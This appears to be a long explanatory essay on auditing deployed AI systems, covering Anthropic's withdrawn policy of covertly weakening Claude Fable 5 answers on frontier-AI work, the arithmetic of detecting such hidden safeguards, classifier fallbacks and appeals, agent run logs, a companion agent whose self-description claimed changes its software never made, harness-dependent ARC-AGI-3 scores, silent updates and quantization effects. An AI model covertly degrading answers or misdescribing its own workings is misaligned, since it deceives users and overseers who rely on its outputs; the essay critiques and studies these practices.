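Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train a rival). In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that another model, Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests and that users would "be informed whenever this occurs". The announcement left out a fourth area, which appeared only in the system card.

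The original passage in the card concerned requests "targeting frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for a model's first and largest stage of training, software for training across many machines, and AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage the day after the release. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model".

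Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It named three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which the company can use to change how the model answers certain requests.

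Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A developer using Codex could find GPT-5.2's name in a log, but a log of a weakened answer would presumably have listed Fable 5, correctly, as the model that produced it.

Critics learned of the policy from page 13 of the 319-page card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and the backlash began within hours of the release. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the policy and an estimate of its reach, since outsiders would have struggled to discover either. But researchers could not tell from the disclosure which of the answers they had already received to distrust.

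Much of the criticism concerned power as well as secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Notifying users of the limits would not address either objection. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

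Anthropic backed down on 10 June and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that API requests would return a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. The new passage describes a classifier that triggers a fallback, with a notice in the apps, and omits the three methods and the traffic estimate. The changelog records the replacement but does not quote the old wording, so checking that wording requires an earlier copy of the card or a quotation such as Willison's. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces much of the same passage word for word.

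Press summaries are a poor substitute for the card. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the original safeguard would "default to a less capable model", which the card had expressly ruled out. A reader of that article would mistake the June case for a repeat of February's, when the answering model's name was at least in the logs.

Anthropic's account of its purpose also varied. In the original card, it cited models' growing ability to speed up their own development and customers who break its terms of service. In the revision, it stressed the danger of helping other developers who lack comparable safeguards. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protected the lead of the United States and its allies in chips and the software that runs them. These aims are compatible, but they would justify different limits.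 For example, protecting that lead would justify blocking work on an adversary's chips, but would hardly justify blocking a university's work on its own training software.

### How many requests it takes to find a hidden safeguard

Suppose an investigator had tried to find the hidden safeguard by testing. If a share *p* of requests is affected and the investigator draws *n* requests at random, the chance that none of them is affected is

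(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% makes *p* equal to 0.0003.

| Random requests | Chance that none is affected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 5,000 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 5% |

An investigator would therefore need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. If none of 1,000 requests were affected, the investigator could say with 95% confidence only that the safeguard affected less than about 0.3% of traffic, which is ten times Anthropic's estimate.

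The table assumes that the investigator can sample independently from all of Anthropic's traffic. In practice, outsiders would have to ask organisations for their records, and Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than one organisation in a thousand. If 100 randomly chosen organisations handed over all their records, there would be at least a 90% chance that none was in the affected group, however many requests the records contained. A 95% chance of finding at least one affected organisation would require records from about 3,000.

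The same concentration helps an investigator who knows which organisations are affected. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected requests and sent an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would be affected, and sampling nine would be enough for a 95% chance of finding an affected one. If they sent ten times the average, 3% of their requests would be affected, and the investigator would need to sample about 100.

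All these figures are for receiving an affected answer. Recognising it is harder, because a capable model also gives poor answers for ordinary reasons. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to compare success rates with the safeguard on and off. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

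Suppose the safeguard cuts success on the targeted tasks from 80% to 60%. An investigator would need about 80 tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a random sample of all traffic, the same safeguard would lower the average success rate by only 0.006 percentage points, and the investigator would need about 700 million tasks in each condition for the same chance of detection.

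Only Anthropic could switch the safeguard off and run the smaller test. An outsider would have had to compare Fable 5 with another model. If Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 on most programming tasks but lost to it on software for training large models, that would have been suspicious but not conclusive, since models are often uneven across tasks.

There was also very little time to examine the hidden safeguard described in the card. The export-control suspension of Fable 5 began on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic had already replaced the safeguard by the time it restored access on 1 July.

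An auditor could avoid most of this arithmetic by obtaining the company's records. These would need to show the classifier version, score, threshold and action taken for each request. The auditor could then count the altered responses directly and have experts review a sample of them. The auditor should also sample requests that scored just below the threshold, because a review of flagged requests alone would miss every dangerous request that the filter let through.

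### What secrecy gained and cost

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining the choice to use a hidden safeguard. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden one "can be targeted more narrowly", which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

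This reasoning is sound up to a point, because every visible refusal reveals something about where the boundary lies. A company that expects people to use this information may also restrict many harmless requests that are close to the dangerous ones, which hurts the users who make them. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

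But Anthropic used visible fallbacks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a determined attacker could do far more immediate harm. It accepted broad classifiers in those areas, and fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, according to the launch announcement. Anthropic therefore did not need to hide a safeguard to use one. Hiding this one mainly saved time and spared some legitimate users from being stopped.

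Those it did catch by mistake would have been worse off. In the blog post *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objects that people can work around a visible mistake but cannot detect a silent one. mkotlikov also points out that software for training a small model uses many of the same patterns as software for a frontier system. A classifier that sees only the code may not be able to tell how large the project is.

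Counting false positives alone misses part of the harm. Suppose secrecy reduces them by four-fifths. Legitimate users as a group are still worse off if each hidden error does more than five times as much harm as a visible one. A researcher who sees a refusal might lose ten minutes, while one who builds on deliberately weakened code might lose a week, and might blame a colleague or abandon a good idea.

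Secrecy also makes the claim of "very few false positives" hard to test. People can't report errors they don't know about, so the company loses a source of corrections and outsiders have no complaints to count. People also can't appeal decisions they don't know about. A student training a small model could have a perfect case for an exemption but not know to ask for one.

A company can give notice without publishing its classifier or threshold. It could tell the student that the request fell under a restriction on frontier AI development and that another model had answered. This would still help some people probe the boundary, and a company might reasonably delay a release until its filter can withstand such probing. Anthropic chose to release early, and users who had no say in that choice bore the risk of hidden errors.

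### Notices, appeals and false positives since June

False positives have fallen considerably in biology. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define restricted content, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules.

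If all the fallbacks that disappeared were harmless, at least 85% of the old filter's biology fallbacks were false positives by Anthropic's revised standard. In the announcement, Anthropic gives no matching figure for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, saying only that it still "generally" triggers for harmful and dual-use research. The 85% drop is therefore good evidence that the filter inconveniences users less, but it doesn't show whether the filter became more accurate or merely less strict. Most users will notice the difference in everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

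Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Biology and frontier AI requests fall back to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. In the apps, a notice explains the switch and a label names the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

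A false positive can affect more than one answer, because the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user may therefore look for the cause in a harmless question when a paragraph in an attached document triggered the classifier.

Customers also pay for some of the classifiers' mistakes. If a biology, distillation or frontier AI classifier stops a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, and it charges separately for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic says this discourages coordinated attacks and applies to the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't publish those rates on the page, so customers can't judge how often they are charged for requests stopped by mistake.

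According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has no special fallback for biology or frontier AI work, but the more capable Opus 5.5 does. The company also says it is factoring in "account trust signals" as it refines these safeguards. Two people could then send the same request and get different treatment for a reason neither could find in its text.

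OpenAI once switched models for some users but now gives them a choice. It says that with GPT-5.6, Codex may display a message that a request needs additional safety checks. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI says it will not "silently switch models through this control". If the reply fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

After OpenAI's systems flag a series of requests as risky, these checks can apply temporarily to every request from the account, including those on unrelated subjects. This is a problem for auditors as well as users, because someone who tests the filter with hundreds of sensitive questions may trigger the account-level checks and then measure a stricter system than most people use. Auditors should arrange the test with the company, or at least record the order of the requests and any warnings.

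The ways to contest a decision are weaker than the notices. Anthropic asks people to use a "Send feedback" button and says their reports help it improve the safeguards, but it does not promise to reconsider the individual request. OpenAI invites users to contact support if it repeatedly blocks clearly harmless work, and asks for the exact message, the time and the request's identifier. A thumbs-down on a response does not immediately lift account-level checks.

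OpenAI comes closer to offering a formal appeal for its most restricted models. *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI may temporarily revoke API access to models that it rates high or critical for cybersecurity risk. Customers who think it has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the 7-day suspension ends. The page gives no deadline for a reply, so an appeal could succeed too late to matter. If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole business because of one person's requests.

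Both companies also run programmes that give approved users wider access. These can help a security firm or laboratory more than repeated appeals, because they prevent many of the blocks. But Anthropic's life sciences programme is for organisations, and its cybersecurity programme does not currently cover Opus 5.5. An independent researcher with a legitimate project may therefore have only the feedback button.

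People who use these models through another company's product depend on that company to tell them when a request has been blocked or sent to a different model. Anthropic's API does not switch models unless the developer has set this up. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a success code and a reason for stopping. If the charity's software checks only for error codes, it could treat the refusal as a normal reply and show the tenant a blank space. Even if the charity records the reason, the tenant won't see it unless the charity has written a message to display.

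## Examining scaffolding and tools

Scaffolding determines far more in an AI product that carries out tasks than in one that only answers questions. Suppose the housing charity turns its assistant into an agent, a system that works through a task in several steps and can use other programs. A tenant uploads a tenancy agreement and asks the agent to write to the landlord and get the deposit back.

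### One letter, step by step

The software first searches the charity's advice library. It finds forty related passages and gives the model the five with the highest search scores. The passage explaining that tenants don't pay for ordinary wear comes sixth, so the model never receives it.

The agreement is thirty pages long, more than the charity pays to process in each request, so the software cuts pages 11 to 20. The deposit clause is on page 14. Unless the software marks the cut, the model may treat the remaining pages as the whole agreement.

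The model then sends a query for the current rules on deposits. The software determines which database receives it and how long to wait. If the database doesn't respond in time, the software can return an error message or an empty result, and the model could easily take an empty result to mean that no rule applies.

Next, the software lets the model write three drafts, and a scoring program picks one. The software shows this draft to the tenant and waits for approval before emailing it. It also adds a note to the tenant's case file without approval, because the charity requires approval only for emails.

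The model wrote the letter, but the charity and its supplier had settled everything else in advance. Even the number of drafts can matter a lot. If each draft has an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But the tenant receives only one letter, chosen by a scoring program. If the program picks a correct draft whenever there is one, the tenant's chance of a correct letter is also 94%, but if it picks at random, the chance is still 60%. A supplier that advertises "94% with three attempts" may be counting correct drafts that no tenant would receive.

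### What a run log must record

An outsider who has only the finished letter can't tell which of these steps went wrong. The run log, the software's record of each task, would have to contain the following.

| Record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The model, its settings and the version of the scaffolding code | Which system produced the letter |
| All search results and their scores, including those left out | Whether the search found the passage on wear |
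| The exact text sent to the model at each step, and what the software cut | Whether the model saw the deposit clause |
| Every tool request and its full result, with the time | Whether the database failed or had no such rule |
| Every draft, its score and the rule for choosing | Whether the software discarded a better letter |
| Every approval request, what the person saw, the reply and the action that followed | Whether the tenant approved the letter that went out |
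| Everything the software saved to memory, merged or deleted | Whether an earlier conversation affected this one |

The log has to include the original outputs as well as the settings, because a rerun may not reproduce those outputs. It also has to include the tool results, because the database may have changed by the time the tenant complains.

With such a log, an investigator can restore the missing clause and rerun the task from that point. They can reuse the recorded tool results only until the new run diverges from the original. If the model sends the database a different query, for example, the log will have no result for it.

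A log like this would contain the tenant's address and the details of the dispute, so the charity couldn't publish it. The charity could still give tenants their own logs and let an auditor read a sample.

Public replays are practical where nobody's privacy is at stake. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. Its staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and released their analysis software. The replays show each action alongside the model's reasoning. The games follow fixed rules, so anyone who repeats the recorded actions should get the same result, which would not be true for an agent that searches the web.

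### Faults that build up between components

Testing each component separately can miss faults that an agent's users encounter. If five components each work in 98% of cases and fail independently, all five work in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵). With twenty components, the figure falls to 67%. Someone who knew each component's failure rate could at least predict these results.

Neumann and Singh describe what they call cascades, in which one component's output changes how the next one behaves. Components can then amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects. A component may pass all its developer's tests and still fail in the product because another component sends it input the tests didn't cover. Neumann and Singh use imaginary systems as examples, but an audit published in September 2026 documents a real case.

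Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, examined Lita, an AI companion that they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues in Japan. Lita was supposed to accumulate observations about each user and about itself. Its software did this in four steps:

1. Compare each new observation with the stored ones by splitting the text at spaces and looking for at least three words in common.
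2. If two observations match, raise the confidence score of the stored one by 0.1 from its starting value of 0.3.
3. When the store is full, delete the observation with the lowest confidence.
4. Put the observations with the highest confidence into the model's input.

Japanese text doesn't normally have spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single long word. Because no two entries could share three words, every score stayed at 0.3. With all the scores tied, the third step deleted the oldest entries. For Lita's observations about itself, the fourth step supplied the eight oldest remaining entries every time, instead of the eight best established.

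A developer who tried the first step on English sentences would have seen it work. The last two steps did what their code specified and would have passed tests with varied confidence scores. The fault would have appeared only when someone ran all four steps together on Japanese text.

Lita kept 106 of 402 observations about users and discarded the other 73.6%. It kept 12 of 61 for the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 for the least talkative. The broken comparison contributed to this loss, but so did the store's limit of three observations on each of four topics, or 12 per person. A working comparison would have merged some repeated observations and helped the software choose which others to keep.

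Ikeda and Ishikawa also estimated how a repair would have affected the 184 entries about Lita itself. They had another model judge which entries repeated earlier ones, and found that 47 would have merged but the store would still have discarded 87. These figures are rough, because two people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed barely more often than they would have by chance, and because a repaired Lita would have written different entries later.

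### What Lita's description of itself left out

Lita's stored notes described it as changing through its conversations. In April, Ikeda used a model to turn the notes into a short self-portrait and seven statements, then revised these and checked them against the notes. Four months later, the audit found that the process meant to build up such changes had never run. Even Lita's developers couldn't detect the fault from the notes, because a list of entries doesn't show whether the software ever combined or strengthened any of them.

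The audit compared the statements with users' ratings, the logs and the source code.

| Claim | Users' view | Runtime records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72% of the rating scale | Sound-related words in 18.2% of the messages it initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Lita remembers past conversations | 67% of the scale | It kept all 253 stored facts and retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
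| Lita understands users' interests | 50% of the scale | Confidence in its observations never rose | Planned accumulation did not happen; understanding unresolved |
| Lita changes through its conversations | One of nine agreed | The software never combined its observations about itself | Planned accumulation did not happen; change unresolved |

Users didn't believe everything Lita claimed, and most did not accept that it had changed. Their ratings were less informative about memory, because they could notice when Lita remembered or forgot something but not that it had discarded hundreds of observations. Commands that listed the memory store's current contents didn't help, because the discarded entries were no longer there.

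This was a small study of one product, and the participants were colleagues of its makers. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody could match a participant's rating to their log. The study can't show how often companions misdescribe themselves, but it gives a good reason to ask for certain records whenever a company claims that its agent learns about its users. These are counts of what the software saved, merged and deleted, and the final confidence scores. They are needed because asking the agent would only produce more text from the same model.

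### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolding can also make a model look much more or less capable. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software. The score reflects both whether a model solves the games and how many actions it needs compared with people.

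ARC Prize had explained the difference in September, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two "harnesses", ARC Prize's word for the scaffolding around a model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and uses compaction to shorten long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With the Provider Adapter, a model that has worked out what a lever does can continue from that reasoning instead of relying only on its notes.

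The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results at four of the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model scored higher with the adapter at the lowest effort level than without it at the highest. On tasks it solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, when it had the adapter. The usual comparison of 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% without it uses the best score for each, but these scores came from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranged from 36 to 81 points.

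The harness had a very large effect on this model, but the adapter changed two things at once, so these results don't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize also cannot see the hidden reasoning, which limits what a replay can explain. An outsider could confirm the moves behind the 99.9% but would have less evidence to explain them than with the Standard harness, where everything the model carries forward is visible.

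The dispute over which score to use began with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The Decoder gives the model's overall scores as 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The second score is almost five times the first, rather than three times as the paper's title suggests, so the figures may come from different sets of games.

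OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. François Chollet, who devised the test, would accept companies' own settings if they reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since decided to publish scores from both kinds of setup, with labels.

Readers still need to find out which harness produced each score. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists 100% for GPT-6.2 without naming the harness. It also lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, although the first score comes from the Standard harness and the second evidently from the adapter. The difference between those scores is 92 points, but the gain was 55 points when both models used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a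 harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the higher score to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

### Whether the same scaffold helps every model

A scaffold that helps one model may do nothing for another. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested this in May in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions or suggesting an independent test, which benchmarks rarely measure.

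Two outside coders first reviewed 16 benchmarks on eight features of how a system works with people. They scored each feature 0 if the benchmark did not measure it, 1 if the benchmark measured it partly or incidentally, and 2 if the benchmark measured it explicitly. All 16 scored 0 on whether a system helps users verify an answer. On whether it lets users steer how the model works, one scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

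The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores. In one of the eight disagreements, a coder thought HELM, a large collection of tests, deserved a 1 for verification because it measures explanations. The team settled on 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users. The complete absence of verification therefore depends partly on a strict definition. The team also chose influential benchmarks instead of a random sample.

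The team put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Twelve questions lacked necessary details, and three were complete. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, making 180 transcripts. The coders scored the transcripts from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions the model had received. When the coders disagreed, the team kept the lower score. These are the average scores for verification support on the twelve incomplete questions.

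| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The verification instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum on all twelve questions and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. GPT-4o's score was low throughout, so it had room to improve, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call it "saturated". Llama did best with the plain instructions, but the differences between its scores could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063).

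Twelve answers per condition are enough to establish the effect on Claude. With so few answers, an improvement of perhaps half a point in GPT-4o could have gone undetected, but that is still far less than Claude's 1.58. The verification instructions also asked for almost exactly what the coders were scoring, so the result partly measures how well each model follows instructions. No users took part, so the study didn't test whether the extra information helped people catch mistakes.

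All four "scaffolds" were system prompts. The experiment didn't vary search, memory, tools or the number of attempts, so it is weaker evidence about scaffolding in the full sense than the ARC-AGI-3 results are. None of the three models is among today's leading ones.

### What a common scaffold can compare

The best argument for testing every model with the same scaffold is that scores are otherwise impossible to compare. If each company uses its own scaffold, a high score may come from a better model or from more engineering around it. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this argument, and propose testing every model with the same set of several scaffolds so that scores can still be compared.

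Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some models over others. In one experiment, Llama came first with plain instructions and Claude came first with the verification instructions. The ARC-AGI-3 ranking also depends on the scaffold. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. But in ARC Prize's results table, which presumably uses adapter scores for both, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. Each comparison is fair on its own terms, but a buyer who knew only one of them could choose the wrong model.

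The right test depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Test that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model does best under these shared conditions? | Several models with one common scaffold |
| What can a model do with its maker's own features? | The model with its maker's scaffold, including the cost |
| How much does the scaffolding contribute? | One model with several scaffolds |
| What will this product's users receive? | The whole product, on requests like theirs |
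| Why did one user get this result? | That user's run log, with reruns from the disputed step |

The charity could use ARC-AGI-3 scores to shortlist models, but not to find out whether its own software cuts deposit clauses. It would have to test that by running the shortlisted models on real tenancy agreements, with its own search limits and approval rules.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a reporting form that would make such limits easier to see. It has six entries, including the scaffolding, the setting in which people use the system, and the combinations that the evidence covers, and it accepts "not measured" as an entry. The November result would then read "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its hidden reasoning preserved and long conversations compacted". A company could still fill most of the form with "not measured", but readers could then see how little evidence it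 had for a broader claim.

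## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Readers can learn from a complete test report which model, scaffold and settings a company used, but not whether the company still serves that system. Suppose the housing charity picked its assistant's model in March because of good published safety results. By the time a tenant asks about a deposit in October, the supplier may have retrained the model, compressed it to save money and tightened the filter, all under the same product name.

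To rely on the March results, the charity needs a chain of custody, meaning checkable links from a published evaluation to the exact system now answering its tenants. It can look for the links in this order:

1. Does the evaluation name a snapshot, one fixed version of the model with its own identifier?
2. Does the company still serve that snapshot?
3. Did the test use the same system prompt, filters and other layers as the product?
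4. Can an outsider verify any of this?

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines how far public information allows such checks. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run models from several developers. Its Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions, plus four for hosts. One person assigned all the scores, recording a source and quotation for each. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies again. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, the team searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

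| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name now points to | 2 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to the evaluation | 0 |

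Two people scoring independently would have been better, especially on questions that need judgement. But anyone can easily recheck whether a safety report contains a particular identifier. The zero in the last row means that outsiders could find no such link, though the companies may well keep one internally.

### Whether the evaluation names a snapshot

A name such as "GPT-5" is usually an alias that a company can point at different snapshots over time. Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their worked example because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. Its system card is forty pages long and gives safety scores by category for several variants.

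In the card, OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but API customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI doesn't say which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who measures a different refusal rate can't tell whether OpenAI has changed the model since the tests or tested a different version.

The auditor would have trouble with the later checks too. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so nobody outside the company can work out which revision governed the tested version. Matching the snapshot also would not guarantee the same prompt, since OpenAI was apparently adding its own hidden instructions to GPT-5 API requests.

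Anthropic partly passed this check. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, its model identifiers refer to fixed snapshots even though they carry no date, and Anthropic states in the Opus 4.7 system card that it tested the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability scores in that card are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means a score may belong to a version no customer can use.

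### Whether the company still serves it

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered models under the name deepseek-chat through its API since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the name covered ten documented releases. Someone who reads that "deepseek-chat" passed a safety test in that period, with no date given, can't tell which of the ten was tested.

In April 2026 DeepSeek (2026) pointed the name at the V4-Flash model and said the name would stop working on 24 July. DeepSeek recorded these changes publicly, so they were not silent updates, which are changes that affect a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. A company can make a silent update by adjusting a filter while leaving the weights alone. A reader who knows the date of a test can use DeepSeek's log to work out which release it covered, which is a good reason for evaluators to print the date.

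DeepSeek continued to change the model behind a name after it retired the old one. Its next V4-Flash, numbered 0731, had the same architecture and size as the preview but new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. DeepSeek changed only the API version and left the model in its app and website unchanged. When it released the finished V4-Pro in August, DeepSeek (2026) told developers that "model names remain unchanged". Their software could keep working without edits, but any test of the preview under that name now described an older model.

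A snapshot's availability can also depend on who hosts it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. In that period, an auditor could still have repeated an old test through Bedrock. The repeat would have been useful but not exact, because a host may add its own layers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* includes the choice of API provider among the settings that can change a benchmark score.

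### Whether the other layers were the same

Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not apply those filters. A refusal rate measured on one service could be wrong for the other, even if both run the same model snapshot.

The comparison is even harder for chatbots. Seven of the nine companies offer both an API and a chatbot, and none says which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. An evaluator could test every snapshot in the API and still not know which result applies to the chatbot.

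DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) announced in November that developers could now use the app's web search, file input and page reading through the API. API tests can therefore come closer to what app users receive. But DeepSeek's service handles the tool calls and assembles the text for the model, so a tester who switches these features on loses control of two layers they could otherwise have held fixed.

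### What compression can change

A model's weights usually take 16 bits each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits so the model can run on cheaper hardware. Developers generally test the full version, but many people use a compressed one.

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured how a model's numerical precision affects its answers about stereotypes. The study covers Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision, Google's Gemma-4-31B at six, and Bonsai-27B, a model that Prism ML trained from Qwen to work at one bit. In the main test, each model continued 160 English articles that opened with a stereotype, five times each. A Claude model judged whether each answer rebutted the stereotype, endorsed it or did something else. Ferrara counted refusals to continue as rebuttals.

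At full precision, Qwen rebutted the stereotype in 85.6% of answers and Gemma in 63.4%. The table compares some of the compressed versions with the full version of the same model, and Bonsai with Qwen.

| Version | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals, in points | Change in endorsements, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 |
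| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 |
| Gemma | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 |

The rebuttal rate fell by no more than about one point in versions with at least four bits per weight, but by at least 24 points in every version below 2.8 bits. Qwen's two most compressed versions often repeated the opening without continuing it, in 26% and 53% of answers. Bonsai and the smallest Gemma kept writing but endorsed the stereotype more often, with Bonsai's endorsements rising from 7.7% to 28.1%. With Google's Gemini as a second judge, the rise was similar for Bonsai but only 5 points for Gemma, so the Gemma result is much less certain.

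The checks that usually accompany a release would have barely revealed this. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice bias test fell by 7.7 points. That drop is a warning sign, but readers could hardly infer from it that endorsements in open-ended writing had more than tripled.

A second test used 320 requests for advice, stories and posts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Endorsements of stereotypes rose by only 1.8 points for Bonsai and 2.4 for the smallest Gemma, and both increases could be due to chance. Rebuttals of stereotypes fell by 11.6 points for Bonsai and 13.4 for Gemma. Much of Gemma's shift came from answers that reached the length limit, while Bonsai more often did what the request asked. The damage therefore depends on the task as well as the precision.

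Ferrara tested only two model families and no version between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so the study can't show at what precision the trouble starts. File names are also a poor guide to precision, since the versions labelled "3-bit" stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. In an earlier op-ed, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara asked that evaluations state the precision and configuration they tested, which would take developers almost no effort. Of the seven hosts on the scorecard, only Together AI discloses the precision of individual models.

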